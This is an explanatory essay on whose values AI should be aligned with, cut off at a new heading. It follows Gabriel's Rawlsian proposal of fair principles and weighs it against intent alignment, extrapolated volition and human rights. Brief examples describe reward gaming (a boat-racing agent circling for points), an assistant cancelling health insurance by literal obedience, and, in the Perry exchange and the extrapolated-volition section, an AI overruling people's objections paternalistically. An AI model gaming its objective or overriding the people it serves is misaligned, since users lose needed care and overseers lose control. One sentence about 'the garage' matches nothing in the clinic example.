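# Fair principles as an answer to whose values AI should be aligned with

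## The question of whose values, and the ideas from Rawls behind the proposal

AI value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with human values. People hold different values, so anyone attempting it must decide whose values a system will follow and have a reason for that choice.

Suppose a system advises a parole board on which prisoners to release. It assesses 100 prisoners from each of two ethnic groups and marks some as high risk. In group A, 50 prisoners would reoffend, and the system marks 50, of whom 40 would reoffend and 10 would not. In group B, 20 would reoffend, and the system marks 20, of whom 16 would reoffend and 4 would not. A judge calls this fair because the mark means the same thing in both groups, a four-in-five chance that the prisoner would reoffend. A defence lawyer calls it unfair because the system wrongly marks one in five of the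 prisoners in group A who would not reoffend (10 of 50), but only one in twenty in group B (4 of 80). A prison chaplain disagrees with both. He thinks a decision about a man's freedom should rest on what that man has done, never on how often people who resemble him commit crimes.

All three have understood the figures. Unless the system predicts perfectly, engineers can even out the wrongful marks only by letting the mark mean different things in the two groups or by missing a larger share of future offenders in one of them. Which loss to accept depends on what a society owes to its prisoners and to their possible victims. The figures here are invented, but the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mentions real parole algorithms that critics in the United States attacked for departing from ideas of fairness basic to criminal justice.

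### The technical part and the normative part

Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them. Chatbots that began to promote abusive content once they could talk freely with people online were technical failures, because their makers had not wanted abuse. The normative part is which values or principles to build in. The judge, the lawyer and the chaplain could each hire excellent engineers and still disagree about which ones to choose.

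Gabriel doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can learn how to load any set of values into a machine and the rest of us can choose the set later. His main example is reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. This closely resembles act utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right action is the one that creates the greatest happiness for the greatest number. It fits less well with rights, which forbid doing certain things to a person however much others would gain. Such limits may be hard to guarantee in a system trained to maximise a total, so the choice of method may favour some values over others. Gabriel also judged that theories which require an agent to weigh reasons were beyond most systems of the time, but today's language models have made that judgement at least partly out of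 date.

Engineers cannot avoid normative questions by letting a system learn its values from human behaviour, because somebody has to choose whose behaviour it learns from. It could learn from everyone, from everyone except sociopaths and fundamentalists, or from a moral expert, if such a person exists and others can recognise her. A parole system that learns from old decisions will learn what earlier boards did, whether or not they were right.

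Two difficulties remain: which values to choose and who has the right to choose them. Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the true morality. He took most of his methods for finding such principles from John Rawls.

### What Rawls was trying to solve

Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher who taught at Harvard for more than thirty years. He wrote about states and constitutions, not AI. His first book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), set out a theory of justice for a liberal society. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he reworked his ideas around modern societies' disagreement about religion and philosophy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* describes as effectively permanent. *The Law of Peoples* (1999) dealt with relations between societies, and *Justice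 as Fairness* (2001) restated the whole theory.

Rawls used the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a citizen's full outlook on God, right and wrong, and how to live. People under free institutions arrive at many conflicting doctrines, and in *Public Reason Revisited* he describes this *reasonable pluralism* as the normal result of freedom. He thought people disagree because the deepest questions are hard and conscientious people with different upbringings and lives answer them differently, not because of stupidity or bad faith. "Reasonable" has a special meaning here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, reasonable citizens will propose and keep to terms that others can accept, provided the others do the same, and will not force their own doctrine on fellow citizens even when they have the votes to do so. A doctrine that rejects the essentials of democracy is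 not reasonable in this sense, as a passage from *Political Liberalism* quoted in Understanding Society's *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011) makes explicit. The definition therefore excludes some people from the start, and applying it to AI would exclude them there too.

Pluralism is a problem partly because citizens with different doctrines must live under one law, which officials enforce. Rawls asked how citizens could rightly impose that law on people who reject the doctrine of those in power. His answer was *public justification*, which requires those who make a rule to have reasons for it that everyone subject to it could accept, whatever else they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives a general form of the test: a public has a justification for a coercive law *L* if and only if each member *i* has sufficient reason *R<sub>i</sub>* to endorse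 *L*. The test concerns the reasons people have, which an opinion poll may not reveal. Theorists usually imagine each citizen as better informed and clearer in thought than she really is, but they disagree about how much improvement to allow. They also disagree about whether *R<sub>i</sub>* must be the same for everyone. Most hold that citizens must share the reasons, or at least the standards for judging them, while a minority allows each person her own reasons.

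A Supreme Court justice who decided a marriage case by citing Leviticus would fail Rawls's version of the test, because many citizens have no reason to treat Leviticus as an authority in politics. *Justice As Fairness* (Rawls, 1985) describes justification as "addressed to others who disagree with us", and such justification has to start from premises that both sides can accept for that purpose.

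Even a law with a good public justification needs people who will keep obeying it willingly. Rawls relied for this on an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same principles for different moral or religious reasons. In 1965, for example, the Second Vatican Council declared that every person has a right to religious freedom, and it grounded that right in human dignity as revealed by the word of God. An atheist can defend the same right on secular grounds. Rawls distinguished this kind of agreement from a truce between groups too evenly matched to fight, which may collapse as soon as one of them grows stronger. In an overlapping consensus, each group has moral reasons to keep to the principles even if it becomes the stronger one. Rawls did not claim that every society could reach such a consensus.

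Rawls wrote his principles for the *basic structure* of a society, meaning the constitution, legal system, economy and family that together distribute rights, duties and the benefits of cooperation. He picked these institutions because they shape people's prospects and even their characters, and because hardly anyone can opt out of them. He did not offer rules for every choice in private life. In the 1985 essay he explicitly left open whether his conception could extend to other kinds of society or become a general moral theory. Gabriel acknowledges that political theorists developed these ideas for the state, so applying them to AI needs a separate argument.

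### The original position and the veil of ignorance

To find principles for the basic structure, Rawls imagined a meeting he called the *original position*. Each citizen has a representative, and the representatives must agree, once and for all, on the principles that will govern their society. If they knew whom they represented, those representing powerful citizens would use that power to bargain for favorable principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* illustrates this problem with John Locke's seventeenth-century version of the social contract, in which everyone knows their own wealth, sex and religion. Propertied men could therefore secure an agreement that denied the vote to all women and to men without enough property.

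Rawls therefore placed the representatives behind a *veil of ignorance*. In *A Theory of Justice*, he writes that they do not know their place in society, their class, their natural abilities, their psychological leanings or their own conception of the good. They also do not know how rich their society is or how its government works. They do know general facts of psychology and economics, and that resources are limited but not desperately scarce. They also know that citizens hold conflicting doctrines, and that people will want what Rawls called primary goods whatever they believe. These include liberties, opportunities, income and the social conditions of self-respect. Each representative tries to get as much of these goods as possible for the citizen they represent, without knowing who that citizen is.

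The economist John Harsanyi imagined a thinner veil than Rawls's, behind which a chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person he will be. Harsanyi argued that such a chooser would favour whatever produces the highest average satisfaction. Rawls hid people's desires as well, because unjust institutions help to form them. In a segregated society, for example, a chooser who gives equal weight to everyone's preferences gives weight to racist ones.

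The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. That is a fair point about contracts, but Rawls meant the original position as a thought experiment for working out what follows from convictions people already hold. The main ones are that citizens are free and equal and that nobody deserves a larger share for having been born rich, white or male. This reply works for readers who share those convictions, but it gives others less reason to accept Rawls's conclusions.

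### The two principles of justice

Rawls argued that the representatives would choose two principles. In the wording of 2001 they come to this:

1. Each person has the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, compatible with the same scheme for all, and nothing can cancel that claim.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must go with offices and positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must bring the greatest benefit to the least-advantaged members of society.

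Rawls ranked the principles in order of priority. The liberties come first. They include freedom of conscience, speech and association and the right to vote, and a government may not restrict them to increase wealth. For example, a government that drafts soldiers may not exempt college students on the ground that graduates make the economy grow. Fair equality of opportunity comes second and requires more than a ban on discrimination. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whether their parents were rich or poor. The condition about the least advantaged, which Rawls called the *difference principle*, comes last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it by comparing the average lifetime income of three groups in four imaginary economies.

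| Group | Economy A | Economy B | Economy C | Economy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most advantaged | 10,000 | 80,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Least advantaged | 10,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

The difference principle selects C because the poorest group has more there than in any other economy. Everyone is also better off in C than under the strict equality of A. If the three groups are equal in size, average income is about 207,000 in D and 90,000 in C, so maximising the average would mean choosing D, where the poorest group has 10,000 less than in C.

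This looks like an application of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. But in his final statement, Rawls used maximin to defend the equal liberties instead. He argued that a utilitarian society might restrict the religion of a weak minority if the majority gained enough, and that no representative would risk a citizen's deepest commitments when a safe alternative was available. He defended the difference principle by appealing to reciprocity, since it lets the better-off gain so long as the poorest gain too. The rival rule maximises average utility while guaranteeing a minimum. Rawls argued that the difference principle places a lighter burden on the better-off than this rule places on people living at the minimum.

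Neither principle would determine what the parole board should do. Rawls mostly assumed a society whose members follow its rules, and he set criminal justice aside. He expected general principles to become specific in stages, first in a constitution, then in legislation, and finally in decisions on particular cases. The veil of ignorance would thin at each stage, letting decision-makers know more facts about their society.

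Gabriel also drew on social choice theory. List's *Social Choice Theory* defines the field as the study of collective decision procedures, which turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into a collective result. Its questions include how a group can choose a winner from a set of options, what properties different voting systems have, and when a voting system is democratic.

### The works in order

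Gabriel released a preprint of his article in January 2020, and a summary on DeepMind's website, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). The journal *Minds and Machines* published the article online that October. In it he asked what AI systems should align with, and whether there is a fair way to decide this when people disagree about morality.

In January 2021 Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi followed with a book chapter, *The Challenge of Value Alignment*. They asked how the problem relates to older work on technology and social values, and how AI could be aligned with the many values of whole groups of people, up to the global scale. In his essay *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Daedalus* in spring 2022, Gabriel turned from the choice of principles in general to Rawls's own theory and asked what it requires of AI systems used in a society's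 major institutions.

In April 2023, Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, published *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They tested empirically whether people who do not know their own position in a group choose different principles for an AI assistant from people who do, and whether they stand by their choice once they learn their position. In 2025, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling returned to the philosophical question in *A Matter of Principle?* and asked what it would take to justify an AI system's conduct to the people it affects.

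## Why fair principles, and not true morality, preferences or instructions

Gabriel reaches his proposal largely by ruling out the alternatives. In outline, the argument of his 2020 article has six steps:

1. The way engineers build a system affects which values it can hold, so the choice of values cannot wait until the engineering is done.
2. A system that follows only instructions, intentions, preferences or interests will sometimes help its user do something foolish or wrong, so it also needs moral principles.
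3. People who reason freely and well hold different moral beliefs, and nobody has a theory that could persuade them all.
4. A powerful system built on one moral doctrine would therefore make many people live under values they reasonably reject. This is *value imposition*, and it can amount to domination.
5. People who disagree about morality as a whole can still agree on principles for one limited subject.
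6. The task is therefore to find principles for AI that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

### Why the choice of values cannot wait

Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because reward-maximising systems fit closely with utilitarianism and less easily with other moral theories. Some of these theories require only that people have *enough* of something, such as respect. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed "quantilizers" to behave roughly like this, treating a top tier of good outcomes as equally acceptable instead of pursuing the best one. Rights are harder to accommodate. Engineers can add constraints to a maximising system, but they have to specify every constraint in advance. The system also tends to respect constraints only approximately, which gives little protection to a right such as a prisoner's right not to be tortured.

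Lucas Perry, who interviewed Gabriel for the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), suggested a way round this. A system trained to maximise happiness might find happiness too hard to calculate directly, and learn to respect rights as an effective way to increase it. Gabriel doubted that the system would arrive at a morality based on rights, since some things, such as human dignity, have to matter for their own sake. A system that respected rights only because doing so was useful would have no reason to continue once it stopped being useful.

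Gabriel also admitted that much of this was conjecture, because nobody had really tried to build a full utilitarian or Kantian agent. His evidence supports only the modest conclusion that engineers who want a system to be open to many values will probably have to design it that way.

### Six things a system could align with

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for a system that serves one person:

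- **Instructions:** it does what the person tells it to do.
- **Expressed intentions:** it does what the person means.
- **Revealed preferences:** it does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer.
- **Informed preferences:** it does what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
- **Interests:** it does what is objectively best for the person.
- **Values:** it does what it morally ought to do, as the person or their society defines this.

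Suppose a man asks an AI system to manage his household's money. His elderly mother lives with him, and he has access to her savings account. He tells the system to cut his monthly spending as far as possible, and it follows his *instructions* by cancelling his health insurance. Gabriel's own examples are King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

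A system that followed the man's *intentions* would have kept the insurance. It would need to know a lot about language, culture and institutions, and Gabriel agrees that researchers should work hard on this. But intentions can be malicious or misinformed. The man may ask the system to move his mother's savings into his own account, and mean it. Intentions are also incomplete, so a system that works quickly will face choices the man never thought about.

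To fill the gaps, the system could watch what he does. He bets on football every evening, so it sets aside money for betting. Gabriel has several objections to relying on *revealed preferences*. People prefer things that harm them, because of addiction or because they do not know better. They have preferences about how other people live, including other people's sexuality, and a system that counted these automatically could restrict those people's freedom. People also adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has always been poor may want less than she is entitled to. Inferring goals from behaviour is also technically difficult, because many different sets of goals would make the same behaviour the best choice. The man may bet because he enjoys the risk or because he expects to win, and the system cannot tell which from his bets alone.

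Preferences are nevertheless the usual substitute for values in technical research. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences. They drew their sample from work published between 2016 and 2024 that cited four influential papers. Three of these describe training methods based on human preferences or feedback, so the sample probably leans towards researchers who use such methods. Even so, the result fits Gabriel's doubts about the simple thesis. When training relies on people choosing between two answers, it is convenient to treat a value as a preference for one of them.

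The system could act instead on the man's *informed preferences*, meaning what he would want if he knew the odds and reasoned well. He would probably stop betting, but he might still want his mother's savings. David Hume argued that a person can have full information and reason perfectly about means while wanting almost anything. Other philosophers, including Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit, hold that reason also rules out some ends. On their view, it would be irrational to give up one's health and friendships to count the blades of grass in a field. Gabriel thinks AI should not depend on a view about which ends reason requires, because there is too little agreement on the question.

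Gabriel finds less disagreement about people's *interests*. Most people accept that health, physical security, education and social relationships make a life go better. A system that promoted the man's interests would not pay for his betting, and Gabriel suggests, as a rough limit, that acceptable AI should not act against human interests. But the man might benefit greatly from having his mother's savings. If the system counts her interests as well, it needs a way to weigh them against his, and adding the two together can give the wrong answer. For example, punishing an innocent person to prevent violence may benefit a society on balance, but it would still be wrong. The idea of interests also doesn't determine whether animals or people not yet born should count.

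The remaining target is *values*. Moral principles can combine the other targets by letting a person direct the system within limits. Gabriel's example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else. A system guided by it would let the man budget however he liked but refuse to take his mother's money. Its designers would not have to know whether moral facts exist, because in practice they can build in only people's beliefs about value. Shared beliefs help a community cooperate whether or not moral facts support them.

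In principle, one could work out the first five targets from information about the man himself. For the sixth, somebody has to choose principles, and the man's own principles or his society's may be bad. Gabriel has therefore given good reasons for wanting principles, but so far none for preferring any particular set.

### Why not build in the true morality?

One answer is to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any theory we now have is the whole truth. The leading Western theories either have strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leave too much undecided. Some writers hope that humanity, perhaps with help from AI, will settle which theory is true during a "long reflection", a period devoted to moral questions once the species is safe from extinction.

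Gabriel argues that even someone who found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone, because of what Rawls calls reasonable pluralism. A powerful system built on that theory would impose it on everyone who remained unconvinced. Reasonable pluralism also counts against a popular way of handling moral uncertainty, which is to assign a probability to each theory and choose the action that does best on balance. Reasonable people will assign different probabilities.

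MichaelA (2020), in *[Article review] Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a review posted on a web forum, considered this argument too hasty. Even if no present theory is true, people might discover a true one later. By then, they might have much greater intellectual abilities, or be able to follow the reasoning that led to the discovery. Anyone who still disagreed might be reasoning badly, in which case their disagreement would deserve less weight.

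MichaelA is right that Gabriel presents a likely claim as certain. But developers choosing values for a system today have neither the true theory nor a public ready to accept it, so the objection mostly concerns the distant future. For that case, Gabriel relied on a different point in the interview, which is that even someone who has the true theory and good grounds for confidence in it has no right to make other people live by it. Many people in the past did terrible things to others because they were sure they had found the moral truth. Philosophers who emerged from a thousand years of reflection would still meet people who reasonably disagreed with them. If their arguments could persuade everyone, they could win through ordinary politics and would not need to impose anything.

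If the theory is true but people remain unpersuaded, this approach might rule out some good options, as Gabriel accepted. Perry countered that a being that knew vastly more than we do about well-being might overrule us as a parent overrules a child, and that perhaps we object to domination only because humans are so often wrong. Gabriel replied that many people value autonomy for its own sake, because of the kind of creatures humans are, and that even an excellent paternalist would need political legitimacy. A utilitarian who puts the prevention of suffering first has little reason to accept this reply. The argument from disagreement to fair principles therefore needs a separate moral premise, that nobody may impose values on people who reasonably reject them.

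### "Political not metaphysical"

Gabriel concludes that alignment is a "political not metaphysical" problem, borrowing the subtitle of Rawls's 1985 essay. He begins, as political liberals do, from the conviction that people are free and equal, and looks for principles they could agree on for AI while keeping the rest of their beliefs. He suggests three routes: principles that people across the world already share, principles they would choose behind a veil of ignorance, and principles they arrive at by combining their views or voting. Ideally, he writes, the process would be:

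- procedurally fair, giving no party an arbitrary advantage;
- concrete enough to produce detailed guidance;
- stable, so that people can keep to the results over time;
- comprehensive, leaving few gaps;
- inclusive of the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate;
- able to deal with widespread moral error.

It is hard for a process to pass all these tests at once. Nearly everyone can agree that a parole system should be fair, because the word leaves open what fairness requires. But the judge in the earlier example will object if the system's designers require it to mark the same share of harmless prisoners in each ethnic group, and the defence lawyer will object if they require the mark to mean the same thing in both groups.

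Moral error is harder still. Past societies accepted serious injustices, and ours may be accepting some now. In the interview, Gabriel mentioned the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people online decided whom a self-driving car should hit in an unavoidable crash. He said that people in many parts of the world thought the lives of the rich mattered more than those of the poor. Calling this a mistake means applying a standard that those participants did not use. Gabriel wants people to argue in public for better principles until others come to endorse them, rather than building the participants' view into AI or overruling them by decree. He does not explain what a system should do in the meantime.

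### From one user to everyone affected

The six targets mostly concern one person and one system. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) argue that most technical research shares this focus and so leaves out a large part of the problem. They propose a wider goal, *social value alignment*, in which AI systems embody principles widely endorsed by the people the systems affect.

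They place AI in a longer history of technologies that favour some people over others. One of their examples is Interstate 20, a highway in Atlanta. Mayor Bill Hartsfield wanted it to separate white and Black neighbourhoods, and planners routed it to do so. The highway was well aligned with the mayor's intentions, but the Black residents it was supposed to hem in would have judged it differently. A parole system or a medical diagnostic tool can likewise satisfy the institution that bought it while working badly for some of the people it assesses.

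Gabriel and Ghazavi think AI makes the problem more acute, because designers can build a richer set of values into it than into a road, and it may find solutions they did not expect. Engineers who write a moral theory into the system must either trust their own moral beliefs or use public principles, which are hard to find. If they instead let the system learn from behaviour or feedback, they may not be able to tell exactly what it has learned.

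The chapter gives two reasons for involving the public. One comes from Mill, who thought each person knows only part of the truth, so a wider discussion should produce better principles. The other is that people have a right to a say in technologies that profoundly affect them. This second reason would hold even if a small panel of experts could write better principles alone. Gabriel and Ghazavi do not specify how wide the endorsement has to be, or what developers owe to those who withhold it.

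### The case for putting the user's intent first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, works with a narrower goal. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined *intent alignment* as an AI system trying to do what you want it to do. He had argued in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that this problem needs its own name to distinguish it from problems such as "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy".

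There is a strong case for solving intent alignment first. A system that is not trying to do what anybody wants will not follow fair principles either, however good the process that produced them. Christiano's usual example is an AI that pursues a future with many paperclips while humanity wants to flourish. One commenter on MichaelA's review compared asking Gabriel's question to buying a pizza cutter when the pizza may never arrive. Another thought it premature to discuss how to combine people's values when nobody yet knows how to specify them. Liberals have a further reason to favor intent alignment, because a system that does what its user wants leaves moral choices to the user. A Catholic and an atheist can each use it in their own way without first agreeing on morality.

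Gabriel accepts much of this. In the interview he called it "precisely right" to put a lot of technical effort into intent alignment, which he and Ghazavi describe as a possible stepping stone. He distinguishes a *minimalist* aim of keeping AI within some plausible range of human values and avoiding unsafe outcomes from a *maximalist* aim of aligning it with the best scheme of values for a whole society or the world. Intent alignment contributes most to the minimalist aim.

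But even the minimalist aim requires limits on what users can make a system do, as the case of the man with access to his mother's savings shows. Before a company offers an assistant to the public, it must decide which requests the assistant will refuse, and the Catholic and the atheist may disagree about those. Christiano's distinction is a good reason for some researchers to work on intent first, but companies already selling AI can't put off the question of values.

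### The case for what humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more ambitious target. He wanted AI to act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to their own ideals and had matured for longer together. An example on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, applies this to one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for the wrong box. A helper who knows that the diamond is in box B can reason that a better-informed Fred would ask for box B, and give him that one. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would make such predictions repeatedly for humanity as a whole, find the desires that converge, and use them to set its own goals.

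The proposal addresses several of Gabriel's worries. The programmers do not have to choose a moral theory, and their own desires get no special weight. It could also correct moral error, because better-informed people might abandon prejudices they hold today. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky explained that humanity's extrapolated volition could change the procedure, or choose to create something other than the AI its designers had planned. This would make it possible to correct mistakes in the original design.

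The practical difficulties are severe. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes a judgment that writing such a program by ordinary methods would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". It also warns that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, partly because he had confused a starting procedure for AI with a description of a good world to live in.

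Gabriel's 2020 article mentions the idea only in a footnote, as one that might need some method of combining people's views. But his arguments about informed preferences apply to it. More knowledge and faster thinking need not change what a person ultimately wants, so convergence would have to come from making people more like those they wished to be, or from having them grow up together for longer. A designer would have to decide how to model such changes. The idea also has a political problem, because a citizen can examine and reject an official's public reasons for a rule, but she cannot examine a machine's prediction of what a wiser version of herself would want. If she protests, the system can treat her protest as a mistake that more knowledge would correct.

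This objection is to replacing real people's acceptance with an idealised choice. It does not rule out every use of an idealised choice, since Rawls's representatives are imaginary too.

### Is fairness any less disputed than the good life?

Gabriel argues that because people disagree about morality, AI should be aligned with fair principles. But reasonable people also disagree about fairness. If disagreement makes it wrong to build one religion into AI, it seems equally wrong to build in one view of justice. A commenter on MichaelA's review suspected that the search for fair principles was the search for morality under another name.

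The political philosopher Michael Sandel raised this difficulty for Rawls in a 1994 review of *Political Liberalism* for the *Harvard Law Review*. He pointed out that citizens of modern democracies argue about affirmative action, free speech and the distribution of income as persistently as they argue about religion. He used the example of libertarians, who reject the difference principle itself, to answer the possible defence that these citizens share principles of justice and differ only in how they apply them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), treated disagreement about justice as a permanent condition of politics. He disagreed with Rawls and concluded that citizens should settle such disagreement by voting as equals, which supports one of Gabriel's three routes.

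Jonathan Quong gave a well-known reply in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). On his account, a disputed view of justice is less of an imposition than a disputed religion. He distinguishes *foundational* disagreements, in which the parties share no premises from which to argue, from *justificatory* ones, in which they share premises but draw different conclusions. A Catholic and an atheist who dispute whether God forbids contraception have a foundational disagreement. Two citizens have a justificatory one if they both believe that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people but disagree about whether higher taxes should pay for hospitals. If the government raises taxes, the citizen who opposed the increase can still see that it acted for a kind of reason she accepts. If the government banned contraception because God forbids it, the atheist would have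 no reason he could accept.

The reply depends on how Quong defines a reasonable citizen. Such a citizen already accepts that people are free and equal and should cooperate on fair terms, so disagreements about justice among reasonable citizens are justificatory by definition. Gabriel faced the same limit when Perry asked him about religious fundamentalists. He conceded that developers might have to impose their values on people who refuse all compromise, and that such people would in a sense be dominated. He said the talk of pluralism seems to rest on a moral claim that people are entitled not to be dominated so long as they are prepared not to dominate others. He was not sure how to defend this claim and left it for further work.

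Quong's reply applies quite well to an AI system that a public body uses within one democracy. The judge, the defence lawyer and the chaplain from the parole example disagree about what fairness requires, but each thinks the state owes its prisoners equal respect. If the parole board adopts the judge's standard, it can give the other two a reason they recognise, even though they would have weighed it differently.

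Quong's distinction carries over less well to a system that people use all over the world, which is the case Gabriel most wants to cover. Someone who believes that God has given men authority over women does not share the premise that people are free and equal, so her disagreement with a liberal developer about justice is foundational. The distinction gives her no reason to accept the developer's principles. The developer could look for premises she shares, but these may be too thin to yield concrete guidance. Otherwise the developer must admit to imposing the idea of equality on her.

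Gabriel has another argument that does not depend on that premise. The psychologist Joshua Greene observed that decent people often end up fighting because of their different moral beliefs, and Gabriel suggests that agreed principles for AI would help to prevent this. Even someone who rejects equality has a reason to avoid conflict. But that reason supports any terms that keep the peace, including terms that favour the strongest, and Rawls did not count such a truce as an overlapping consensus.

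## First route: principles that people across the world already share

Gabriel's first route is to look for an overlapping consensus that already exists and build its principles into AI systems. Those principles would have to be both widely shared and specific enough to guide a machine.

### One society's idea of justice

Within a single country, an AI system could follow the principles of justice that citizens publicly share. Gabriel treats the criticism of American parole algorithms as a sign that this is already happening. He accepts the same approach for non-liberal societies, provided their principles rest on an overlapping consensus of their own.

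He gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a society may support a practice that oppresses some of its members, such as letting husbands use AI to track their wives' movements, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to use AI in that way. Second, decent societies disagree with one another, and AI systems that each follow local morality could carry those conflicts into new areas. Third, AI may be hard to divide by country. Governments have changed how the internet works within their borders, but its basic protocols still shape it everywhere.

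The first reason fits badly with the method. If most people in a society sincerely approve of tracking wives, a consensus against the practice has to exclude them, unless their own tradition contains reasons to reject it.

### Human rights as the shared content

Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is the doctrine of human rights, the rights every person has by being human. He argues that most people agree in practice that individuals deserve protection from violence, and perhaps that they are entitled to food, shelter, health care and education. Some agree because they believe human life is sacred, some because they think of rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because they value rights as a tested way of reducing harm. In his summary for DeepMind, Gabriel called human rights "particularly promising", though "not wholly uncontested".

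The best-known list is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, Prabhakaran, Mitchell, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) recommend it as a baseline for systems used across cultures. They answer the objection that it is Western partly by pointing out that anti-colonial movements relied on it. They consider respect for human rights necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI. They also concede that the language of rights may not capture every collective good or question of distribution, and that things other than human life matter.

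Gabriel's claim that rights have several foundations relies on *The Relative Universality of Human Rights (Revised)* by the political scientist Jack Donnelly (2006). Donnelly argues that before the seventeenth century no society, Western or otherwise, widely endorsed equal and inalienable rights for every individual. He argues that the idea spread because modern markets and bureaucratic states threaten people in similar ways everywhere, and rights have been the most effective protection so far. People with very different doctrines could therefore accept human rights as a political standard without agreeing on why they are valid.

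Donnelly's evidence includes the six core human rights treaties, which in May 2006 had an average of 166 parties, about 85 per cent of all states. This shows what governments have signed, which may differ from what their citizens believe. Donnelly observes that many governments grossly violate these rights and that enforcement is left almost entirely to governments. He also suggests that ordinary people, after considerable reflection, would draw up a list much like the Declaration. That would be the consensus Gabriel needs, but Donnelly offers it as his own impression and cites no survey.

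The political philosopher Joshua Cohen (2004), in *Minimalism About Human Rights*, warns against looking for rights in the overlap between existing traditions, because each tradition has rival versions and together they may share little more than a ban on physical violence. Cohen would start with an account of what every political society owes its members that isn't based on any one religion or philosophy. Followers of each tradition would then decide whether they had their own reasons to accept it. He quotes the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions that led to the Declaration: "we agree about the rights, but on condition that no one asks us why."

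Cohen tests this on Confucianism and Islam. Confucian thought regards a person primarily as a son, a subject or an official, with duties to match. But a son who is enslaved or starving cannot carry out his duties to his parents, so he can demand protection on the basis of those duties. On one reading of Islam, God's law specifies right conduct in every detail, which seems to leave freedom only for people with correct beliefs. On another, human understanding of that law is fallible and final judgment belongs to God, so a ruler who forces people to believe takes over God's role.

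Cohen leaves it to Confucians and Muslims to decide whether these are the best readings. He has shown that an overlapping consensus is possible, but a developer who wants to avoid imposing values today needs an actual one. His method also changes Gabriel's first route. Somebody has to write the list before the traditions can respond to it, so AI developers who followed Cohen would be proposing principles that people might come to share rather than collecting ones they already share.

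### Rights that forbid and rights that require

Even if everyone accepted human rights, designers would still have to decide which ones an AI system should follow. *Negative rights* protect people from interference, such as torture or theft. *Positive rights* entitle people to goods such as education or medical care. Gabriel thinks negative rights have wide support but only rule out certain actions. Positive rights would also give an AI system goals, but he thinks they have much less support in practice.

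Suppose a health ministry has one mobile clinic and asks an AI system to plan where to send it next month. The clinic could go to a town of 6,000 people, who have a doctor but wait weeks to see her, or to four mountain villages with 900 people and no doctor. A third plan would pay for both trips by selling patients' medical records to an insurer. The negative right to privacy rules out the third plan but allows the system to choose either of the others, or to send the clinic nowhere.

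A positive right to health care rules out the garage. It also favours the villages if it means that everyone should have basic care before anyone has more, but it may favour the town if it means treating as many patients as possible. A government that thinks people should buy their own health care would object to building the right into the system at all.

Gabriel may exaggerate how much more support negative rights have than positive ones. David Miller, in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, finds widespread though not universal agreement that human rights include positive ones. More than 170 states have joined each of the two main United Nations covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first of these and China only the second. The covenants do not divide neatly into negative and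 positive rights, but their membership gives little sign that the world accepts negative rights and doubts positive ones. If Gabriel means that governments do less to provide medical care than to refrain from violence, he would need different evidence.

The distinction itself is also shaky. According to *Basic Rights as Human Rights in Henry Shue*, the philosopher Henry Shue considered it a false dichotomy. A right to physical security, for example, is worth little without police and courts, which cost money. *Legal Duties*, a guide from the Center for Economic and Social Rights, therefore classifies duties instead, as duties to respect, protect or fulfil. In the clinic example, *respecting* privacy means not selling the records, and *protecting* it means stopping other people from stealing them. *Fulfilling* the right to health means bringing a doctor to people who have none. The designers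 still have to decide which of these duties the machine should have.

### Why a right against the state is not yet a rule for a machine

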